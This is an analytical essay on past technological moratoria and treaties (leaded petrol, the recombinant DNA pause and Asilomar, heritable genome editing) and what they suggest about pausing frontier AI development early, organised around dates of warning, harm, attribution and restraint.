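# Technological restraint before and after harm: past moratoria and treaties, and what they suggest about pausing AI early

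## What counts as restraint before or after harm

Technological restraint means deliberately holding back a technology that people could develop or use. Governments, companies and scientists have all done this, sometimes because a technology had already hurt people and sometimes because they feared it would. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. In two of his many candidate cases, states gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons. In a 2000 essay on emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), the computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of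 those that are too dangerous. Maas's word "indefinitely" is too narrow, because much of the history consists of temporary halts, which also count as restraint.

The absence of a technology does not by itself show restraint. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Restraint requires that someone expected to gain from a technology and gave up that gain because they feared harm. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test, collecting cases in which the feared harm would not have fallen directly on the actor who held back. That condition would exclude much ordinary prudence, such as a government holding back to protect its own population, so the wider test is more useful for comparing past moratoria and treaties.

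### Forms of restraint

A research pause stops laboratory work before there is a product to sell, and scientists can sometimes declare one themselves. A ban on deployment or use leaves the knowledge, and perhaps existing stocks, in place but forbids anyone from using them. A production phase-out reduces the output of something already on the market, usually in dated steps, which gives manufacturers time to adopt a substitute that provides most of the same benefit. A treaty is an agreement among states that can include a pause, a ban or a phase-out. Treaties are vulnerable to defection, in which one party continues or resumes the restrained activity while others hold back. Parties usually address this through verification, which means checking on one another.

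A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined activity, voluntary or binding, usually until stated questions are answered. People often use the word for a proposed halt too, which should be distinguished from an actual one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), about 60% of the public supported the request in polling that year. Even with that support, the letter was a call for restraint. It would have led to observed restraint if a developer had skipped a training run that it would otherwise have started.

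### Before and after harm

Anticipatory restraint means limiting a technology before anyone has observed the feared harm. Reactive restraint means limiting it after the harm, or a crisis tied to the technology, has become visible. The distinction is clear for a single accident with an obvious cause, but many technological harms don't happen that way. People may fall ill years before researchers agree on the cause, and a government that acts during those years is responding to harm whose cause is still unproven. A technology can also injure two groups of people decades apart, so a law passed in between comes after the harm to the first group but before the harm to the second.

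Recording four dates for each case removes most of the confusion about whether restraint came before or after harm: when a credible warning appeared, when harm became publicly visible, when science attributed the harm to the technology, and when restraint began. Attribution means scientific agreement that a technology caused a harm, which requires more than a suspicion or a single striking study. For its collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency similarly asked specialists to identify the dates of early warnings and trace how people had used or ignored the information.

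A warning is credible if someone with relevant knowledge gave a reason that others could check, whether or not the warning later proved right. Counting only warnings that proved right would leave out false alarms, where a warning led to restraint but the danger turned out to be negligible, and would make early action look wiser than it was.

### The four dates in leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop engine "knock", the premature ignition of petrol, and its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead worked. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads and threaten public health. The Surgeon General asked the chairman of General Motors about the risk. Midgley replied that the company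 had considered it seriously, though it had collected no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

The harm from leaded petrol became visible in October 1924, when five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another and 35 more showed severe neurological symptoms. At least six workers had died at two other sites. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry and public health scientists together in Washington for a meeting that lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said that nobody had shown a risk to the public. A physician who had treated many of the victims called for restraint, wanting the fuel off the market until someone had proved it harmless. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, then suspended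 sales until a committee of scientists had studied the matter. This suspension counts as a moratorium because it had a defined scope and a question to settle.

The pause ended in 1926. The committee had examined 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers over seven months and found "no good grounds" for prohibition. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the Public Health Service to continue the research, but the service never did. For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive.

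Harm to the wider public has no date as clear as October 1924. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued in a medical journal that the lead levels doctors regarded as normal were far from natural. By his measurements, modern people carried about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as pre-industrial people. Senate hearings in 1966 considered whether low levels of lead could be poisoning people without obvious symptoms. Germany capped the lead content of petrol from 1972, and in December 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to reduce lead in petrol in stages. Manufacturers sued, arguing among other things that lead in the air had poisoned nobody. They won at first but lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that action under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". In 1979 Herbert Needleman published a study of milk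 teeth from more than 2,000 children, which found that children with more lead in their teeth tended to have lower intelligence scores.

The attribution of harm to lead is more safely dated to a range, 1969 to 1979, than to a single year. Our World in Data, a research website, dates the first clinical studies showing toxic effects to 1969, while Needleman and Gee give most weight to the 1979 study. In Britain in 1980, an official committee could reach no clear conclusion about small amounts of lead, and as late as 1988 a report for the Medical Research Council stopped short of calling urban exposure definitely harmful. Needleman took part in this dispute, and industry attacked his character over it, so his chapter with Gee is partly a participant's account. His reading of events affects the date of attribution, but not the dates of rules and court rulings.

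| | Workers making the additive | Public breathing the exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | Physicians had long known lead as a hazard of the trades | 1922, repeated at the 1925 meeting |
| Harm publicly visible | October 1924 | About 1965–66 |
| Attribution | By May 1925; the dispute was over blame | 1969–1979, later for British official committees |
| Restraint | New York's sales ban; Ethyl's suspension, 1925–26 | The same two measures, on suspicion; lasting limits from 1972 in Germany and 1973 in the United States |

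Neither Ethyl's suspension nor the American rule of 1973 can be classed simply as restraint before or after harm. The suspension was reactive because deaths in the plants had set off the crisis. But it was also anticipatory, because the committee had to judge the danger of slow poisoning in the streets, which nobody had observed. The 1973 rule came after harm was visible but before its cause was firmly established.

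The date of a decision does not by itself show the motive for it. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so when General Motors announced in 1970 that its new cars would carry them, the company that had introduced leaded petrol had its own reason to get rid of it. Restraint can also start later than the decision. The British government decided in 1971 to cut the lead in petrol by more than half by 1976, then let the deadline slip until European law required the change. Germany made its cuts on schedule. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995, European states agreed on theirs in a 1998 treaty, the Aarhus Protocol, and 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. A case may therefore need a separate restraint date for each country.

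### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1925 a single company could take leaded petrol off the market with an announcement. Commercial production was about two years old, and Midgley had shown in 1921 that a car would run well on a blend containing 30% alcohol. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. In 1973 American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year, the manufacturers could fight the EPA in court, and people had forgotten the alcohol alternative.

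David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described the general form of this predicament in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people could control it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become slow and costly. Collingridge called the reason for this later difficulty entrenchment, meaning that a technology becomes hard to reshape once society has adapted to it. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision the "control cost" and wanted decision-makers to prefer options that kept it low.

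Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved. He advised keeping several technical options open, favouring small and reversible commitments, and continuing to monitor a technology after its adoption. He saw competition between firms or states as an obstacle, since rivals tend to perfect the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to decide in advance who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions against powerful interests.

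The ignorance in the first half of the dilemma is also partly a choice. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) treats the dilemma as a product of human decisions and institutions, and the history of leaded petrol supports this. The 1926 committee had identified the missing research, but no public body funded it. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the industry funded, dominated the field for decades. Genus and Stirling use the term "Kehoe problem" for when a few experts capture a research field, which is one of the obstacles to criticism that Collingridge identified. A pause produces knowledge only if independent researchers use the time to study the technology's effects.

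*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that late action can fail altogether, however good the information behind it. Its example is a pandemic, where closing borders helps most before the disease has spread. The analogy supports acting early when harm spreads quickly and cannot be undone. It applies less well to a slow, cumulative poison such as lead, where a late phase-out still does a great deal of good. Americans' mean blood lead level fell by more than 90% during the US phase-out.

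### The question for AI, and the choice of cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An agreement to pause its development is hard to reach early, when evidence of danger is weak, or late, when incentives to continue are strong.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called a related problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and rules can become entrenched too. The 2026 report also finds that some AI risks have already produced documented harm, such as fraud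 and non-consensual intimate imagery, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. A pause now could therefore be reactive towards the first kind of harm and anticipatory towards the second, much as Ethyl's suspension was in 1925.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt by treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, but they expect that delay will make monitoring harder as AI hardware spreads.

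Past cases can help with a choice of this kind even when nobody knows what a new technology will do. As Genus and Stirling read him, Collingridge thought that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes. The following sections cover recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing, mirror bacteria, the ozone layer, nuclear testing, and poison gas together with blinding lasers. These cases include both voluntary research pauses and binding treaties. Some of the restraint held and some broke down, and the dangers had been proven to very different degrees. Several cases don't fit neatly into before or after harm, which makes them better tests of the four dates than cases that do.

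These cases are not a random sample, so the share of successes among them cannot be used to estimate how often restraint works. Larger collections have the same problem. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, and Maas warns in a Verfassungsblog essay that technologies nobody built leave few traces.

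## Recombinant DNA: a research pause before any accident

Ethyl stopped selling leaded petrol in 1925 because workers had died. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, although nobody had fallen ill and nobody knew of any dangerous organism the work had produced. The pause lasted about seven months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and people have since proposed it as a model for other fields, including AI.

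Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) describes a typical experiment in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. Scientists use enzymes to cut one organism's DNA into fragments, then join a fragment to a vector, a piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The vector can be a virus or a plasmid, which is a small DNA molecule that bacteria carry apart from their chromosomes. The vector then carries the foreign DNA into a host cell. In the early 1970s the usual host was the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). This was the main cause of concern, because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

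### From a halted experiment to a public letter

Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University in December 1970. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory mammals, to a plasmid and put the result into E. coli, so that the bacteria would copy the viral genes for study. In June 1971 she described the plan during a training course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, an instructor on the course, feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes could give people cancer.

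Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature*, proposing that scientists ask whether a dangerous experiment needs to be done at all. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that the two men never sent it because they feared the laboratory's director, James Watson, would take it as criticism and retaliate. The first specific warning therefore reached Berg privately. He was annoyed at first, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. His group still built the hybrid molecule and published the method in 1972, but did not put the molecule into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg had never planned to do so, but Mertz's plan and Pollack's recollection suggest that he had.

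Scientists in Europe were discussing the hazards at about the same time. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history written for the fiftieth anniversary of the later Asilomar conference, describes a 1971 summer school at Erice in Sicily, where Berg lectured on his hybrid molecules and about eighty people argued about genetic engineering until midnight. In January 1973 Berg organised a first meeting about the dangers of working with tumour viruses, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. At the meeting, Francis Black of Yale, whom Yi quotes, argued that safety measures would use up grant money and delay progress against cancer, so scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

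By the summer of 1973 the question had become more urgent. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had found a much easier way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria. They had used it to put antibiotic-resistance genes into E. coli and, with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had done the same with toad DNA. When Boyer described the method at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the conference, wrote the letter, and *Science* published it on 21 September 1973. In June 1974 the biochemist Hans Kornberg (1974) wrote to Berg from Leicester, England, that the letter had impressed him enough to bring it before two committees.

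The Academy asked Berg to chair a committee. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them wanted to do the same tumour-virus experiment, even though Berg had given it up. The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974 and agreed to ask for a pause.

### The experiments the Berg letter covered

*Science* published the committee's appeal on 26 July 1974. In this text, usually called the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

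- **Type 1** meant building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
- **Type 2** meant linking all or part of the DNA of cancer-causing viruses, or of any other animal virus, to self-copying DNA such as plasmids or other viral DNA.

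The letter asked for a halt to only part of the field. It asked scientists who wanted to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria to weigh their plans carefully, since many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses, but they were free to go ahead. Most experiments outside these groups could continue.

The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It said the pause should last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause was therefore a moratorium in the full sense, and it had an approximate date for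 deciding whether to end it.

### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reports that 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how scientists could do the work safely.

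Seven months into the pause, the scientists at the conference had little new evidence and still could not say how hazardous the experiments were. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult. Scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, and less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder their survival.

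The prospects for containing the organisms had improved. Participants realised that they could breed bacteria and vectors that would barely multiply outside a laboratory, and they judged that this could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They therefore agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The statement set out four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and recommended that precautions start strict and change as knowledge improved. It still advised against a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and working with more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products.

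The organisers had also considered how their recommendations would look. Encyclopedia.com's *Asilomar Conference* quotes Berg warning that if the recommendations looked self-serving, others might impose standards on the scientists. He said, "We must start high and work down."

*The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace's 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the organisers did not expect consensus and tried to avoid a vote. When participants insisted on one, a large majority backed the recommendations, but Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. Watson and Cohen had both signed the Berg letter seven months earlier, but Watson had since changed his mind. Cohen and Boyer later criticised the process as well. Drawing on their claims, the physician and author Henry Bourne suggested that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some people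 were afraid to vote as they believed. The organisers edited the statement further after the vote, and one working group that disagreed with the recommendations could not get its view published at length beside them. The published statement therefore made the scientists look more united than they were.

### How graded containment let work restart

An NIH advisory committee met straight after the conference and proposed using the conference's recommendations as temporary rules while it wrote fuller ones. NIH agreed. The committee produced a draft in July 1975 and received many critical letters, most from people who thought the draft was too lax. It then revised the draft, comparing three versions line by line and voting on each item. After a public meeting in February 1976, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the guidelines on 23 June.

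The guidelines gave every permitted experiment two ratings. The "P" level set the physical barriers, which were the laboratory and its procedures. The "EK" level, named after the standard laboratory strain E. coli K-12, set the biological barriers, which were limits on how well the bacteria and vector could survive if they escaped. Each barrier was supposed to hold if the other failed.

| Level | What it required |
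|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding aerosols (fine airborne droplets) |
| P3 | The whole laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel, with vectors that have little ability to spread |
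| EK2 | A genetically weakened system, with laboratory tests showing that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose safety researchers had confirmed with further tests, including feeding it to animals |

The pairing depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Researchers could work at P1 with EK1 on DNA from harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with E. coli, since this was unlikely to create a combination that had never occurred in nature. Primate DNA was the most restricted, because it might contain viruses that infect people. It required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do this work.

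Singer's summary also shows how a project could qualify for lighter precautions as researchers learned more about their material. In a "shotgun" experiment, a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing what each one contains. Doing this with bird DNA required P3 and EK2. If researchers first purified the desired fragment to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After a shotgun experiment, researchers could also pick out one colony, identify the DNA it carried, and continue at P2 with EK1 if they found nothing harmful.

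The guidelines still prohibited some experiments. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous classes of pathogen or from certain cancer viruses, or genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum. They also could not conduct experiments likely to make plant diseases worse, transfer drug resistance where this could compromise treatment, or deliberately release recombinant organisms. The guidelines also forbade cultures above ten litres that made a known harmful product, though the advisory committee could grant exceptions. The corresponding British report had similar containment rules but did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

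The NIH guidelines were designed to be loosened over time. NIH committed to reviewing them at least once a year and paid for experiments to assess the risks. It made a major revision in December 1978, then revised them about every three months for several years. Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

### Why almost everyone complied

Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, and Grace and the National Library of Medicine agree. Nobody enforced it, so this means only that no breach came to light.

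Several things made cooperation easier. The field was very small, as the microbiologist Michael Imperiale recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), and this made it possible to keep the work more or less under control. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, wrote that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the method and stood to lose by waiting. The committee had also kept its list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. Scientists could expect a decision within months.

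Money and law mattered too, but mostly after the pause. NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who broke the guidelines, which gave scientists a strong reason to follow them from 1976. No such condition existed during the moratorium. On the last night of Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin warned the scientists about their legal liability if their work injured someone. By several accounts his talk frightened them into producing recommendations the next day, but it cannot explain why they had already held back for seven months. Fear of legislation may have influenced both periods, although the clearest evidence also comes from the conference, where, according to the lawyer Alex Capron, legal experts warned that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if scientists failed to act.

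The guidelines initially bound only research that NIH supported, though other federal agencies later required their own grantees to comply (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies were legally free to ignore them. Grace reports that companies nevertheless followed the rules, often more carefully than universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to avoid trouble. Compliance was less complete when there was a valuable prize to win. Yi describes how researchers at UCSF breached the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene, and argues that such races give little evidence of effective regulation. Because that breach took place at a university, it does not contradict Grace's point about companies, but it does show that compliance with the guidelines was weaker than compliance with the moratorium.

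Congress considered controls but passed none. Some states and localities did regulate the research. The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, banned it and then created an oversight board made up mostly of non-scientists. The National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local proposal became law is therefore too broad. Scientists had largely set the national rules, but their agreement did not settle the matter for people who lived near the laboratories.

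### A false alarm and a reasonable precaution

The dangers turned out to be negligible. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. He had a stake in the technique's reputation, but Grace also found wide agreement that the research had proved fairly safe. The precautions may explain the absence of accidents in the first few years, so the record from the decades after NIH relaxed them is better evidence of safety. Biologists also discovered that genes move between species in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed.

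Some scientists had argued this from the start. The microbiologist Bernard Davis reasoned that recombinant organisms would compete poorly with natural ones. NIH's 1976 environmental impact statement gave an example of a modified bacterium that makes up 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural rival. NIH calculated that the modified bacterium's share would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days if the natural bacterium divides every hour. NIH recognised an important exception, which was that a gene for antibiotic resistance could help its host survive. The Berg letter had singled out this kind of gene under Type 1.

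Judged by its outcome, the warning was a false alarm, but whether the precaution was reasonable depends on what scientists could have known in 1974. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She also points out that people could have urged caution without thinking disaster likely, since even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify preparing for it.

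The pause is easier to defend because it delayed worthwhile experiments for only seven months and left most of the field open. The years of containment that followed were a greater burden, particularly for groups that needed special laboratories, but they also brought benefits that did not depend on the original fear. Many biochemists had moved into the field without training in how to handle microbes, and the rules forced them to learn. I would not call the pause a success at reducing risk, since there was little risk to reduce.

 

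Grace thinks that the same measures would probably have helped somewhat against a severe danger, but she finds it unclear whether they would have reduced the risk substantially. In her example, organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and good procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. The weakened E. coli also proved hardier than its designers had believed. Grace thinks that scientists could have moved more experiments into the stricter categories if the risks had looked somewhat worse. She is less sure that they would have shut down a large part of their own field because of a shared sense of moderate public danger, since many wanted to continue their experiments and some held that nobody should ever constrain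 science. Pollack said that he would probably have explained away his worries if the experiment had been his own.

### What the agenda left out

The organisers limited Asilomar to the safety of laboratory experiments and deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. One working group still called for a treaty against military uses. Krimsky objected that the conference considered the experiments scientists were keen to do but ignored commercial ventures and misuse outside universities. Critics also complained that the people deciding stood to gain most if the research went ahead, and that experts in public health and the environment were largely absent.

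Berg replied in 2004 that these other possibilities were still far in the future and that the participants had to deal first with experiments laboratories were already planning. He and David Baltimore, another organiser, believed the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. This is a fair defence of a short meeting with an urgent decision to make. A conference that tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering might not have agreed on anything.

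It is weaker on commerce. Yi shows that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew before Asilomar of the efforts to patent them. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The social questions were also already part of public discussion. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, another of the anniversary histories, describes wide debate in the press about human genetic engineering in the early 1970s.

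At the anniversary meeting in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos said that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways. Imperiale thought it had been appropriate to bring the experts together in 1975, but now believed that researchers should not be the only people with a say. He also doubted that such a meeting could happen again now that the tools are cheap and widespread. Berg had argued in 2004 that the Asilomar method would fail in disputes where economic interests or religious and ethical convictions were already entrenched.

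### The four dates

Scientists paused the research before any harm occurred, and none followed. If a private objection counts as a warning, the credible warning dates from 1971, when Pollack gave Berg a specific reason for concern that other scientists could check. The wider scientific community could act on it only after the letter of 1973.

| | Recombinant DNA research |
|---|---|
| Credible warning | June 1971 in private; 21 September 1973 in *Science* |
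| Harm publicly visible | None |
| Attribution | None; within a few years of the 1976 guidelines, experience indicated that the dangers were minimal |
| Restraint | 1971 in Berg's laboratory; 26 July 1974 for the wider moratorium; 23 June 1976 for the NIH guidelines |

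## Heritable genome editing: repeated calls to pause since 2015

In March 2015 Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter urging restraint on recombinant DNA, joined sixteen colleagues in calling for no one to create children with edited genomes. The 1974 pause had ended after seven months with no known breach. The 2015 appeal had no end date, and scientists have since renewed it in several forms. A researcher in China defied it in 2018 by creating the first of three children with edited genomes.

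### Editing embryos and editing patients

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, pairs a guide molecule that matches the target sequence with an enzyme that cuts both strands there. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a corrected version that scientists supply. The technique is inexpensive, and as Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues (2015) noted in *A Prudent Path Forward*, any researcher who knows molecular biology can use it.

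Doctors already use genome editing to treat patients. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* recounts that in 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease. Such treatments edit somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so a mistake should affect only the patient. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, and the resulting child can pass the edit to later generations. An edited embryo in a laboratory dish can have descendants only if someone uses it to start a pregnancy, and most calls for restraint have applied to that step.

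CRISPR can go wrong in an embryo in several ways. The enzyme may make an off-target change, cutting a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome and damaging a healthy gene. Even at the right place, a cut through both strands can cause a large deletion, where the cell loses a long stretch of DNA while repairing the break. The edit may also reach only some of the embryo's cells, which is called mosaicism. The unedited cells could still cause the disease the edit was meant to prevent, and a test on a few cells may not show what the others contain.

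Even a perfectly accurate edit could do harm, because many genes affect more than one trait. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who is more open to heritable editing than most of his colleagues, has pointed out that proving it safe would mean waiting decades for edited children to grow up.

### Two appeals and a summit in 2015

Early in 2015 rumours spread that scientists had edited human embryos. On 12 March Edward Lanphier and four co-authors responded in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, they asked scientists to agree not to modify human embryos, even for research. They feared that a public outcry would hold back ordinary gene therapies, so the appeal protected an industry as well as future children. Lanphier chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members included companies working on such therapies. Akst's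 *Call for Germline Editing Moratorium* reports his claim that the article reflected the views of the whole organisation.

Baltimore and Berg's group published its own appeal in *Science* a week later, after most of its members had met in Napa, California, in January. They wanted to "strongly discourage" any attempt at germline editing in patients, even where the law might permit it, while society discussed the implications. Unlike Lanphier, they supported laboratory research, because they thought nobody could judge the technique without knowing how accurate it was. Everyone at the Napa meeting was from the United States, and they recommended convening an international group.

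The national science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted that larger meeting in Washington in December. By then Chinese scientists had edited human embryos that could not have survived to birth. The summit's organisers concluded, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), that laboratory research should continue but that nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. They called it "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

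The organisers had no power to enforce any of this and acknowledged that each nation had authority over its own territory. They also did not explain how to measure the societal consensus required by the second condition or who would declare that it existed, so a scientist eager to proceed could interpret the condition generously.

### He Jiankui's announcement

The second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018. He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports the prosecutors' evidence that his team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. The team used CRISPR to disrupt a gene for a protein that lets HIV enter immune cells. Two women became pregnant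 and gave birth to three babies in all.

The experiment exposed the children to unknown risks for little medical benefit, since they were not at high risk of catching HIV. The summit's organisers, chaired by Baltimore, condemned it in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They objected to its weak medical justification, poor design, failure to protect participants and secrecy.

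Yet in the same statement the organisers said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Their conditions included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up. They no longer required broad societal consensus, only "attention to societal effects", and they expected public acceptance to differ between jurisdictions. They still opposed any trial for the time being, but in the same week that the public learned someone had broken the rule, they made the conditions for eventually allowing trials more technical.

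He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December that year, a court in Shenzhen convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reports that the health ministry banned all three from working with human reproductive technology for life, and the science ministry barred them from applying for research funding.

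### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019, nine months before the verdict, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using heritable editing to make children. Eric Lander, director of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, led the group. It also included Emmanuelle Charpentier, who, with Jennifer Doudna, had discovered CRISPR's potential for gene editing. In Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, Lander said that the 2018 experiment and some scientists' focus on regulatory approval at the expense of societal consensus had both shown the need for clearer lines.

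The proposal covered only the implantation of edited embryos and the use of edited eggs or sperm to create a child. It excluded laboratory research and somatic treatment. The group suggested a five-year moratorium, The Transmitter reported. Compliance would be voluntary. Nations would commit to approving clinical use only under certain conditions, and each could set its own rules after the moratorium ended.

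The director of the US National Institutes of Health, Francis Collins, wanted the moratorium to start immediately. The heads of the American academies and the Royal Society published a letter supporting the group's aims. Doudna, who had helped write the 2015 appeal, declined to sign the group's call. She thought the time for such appeals had passed and wanted international requirements with penalties such as the loss of funding, laboratories and the right to publish. Church objected that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter than the voluntary system the group proposed. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, wanted a permanent ban.

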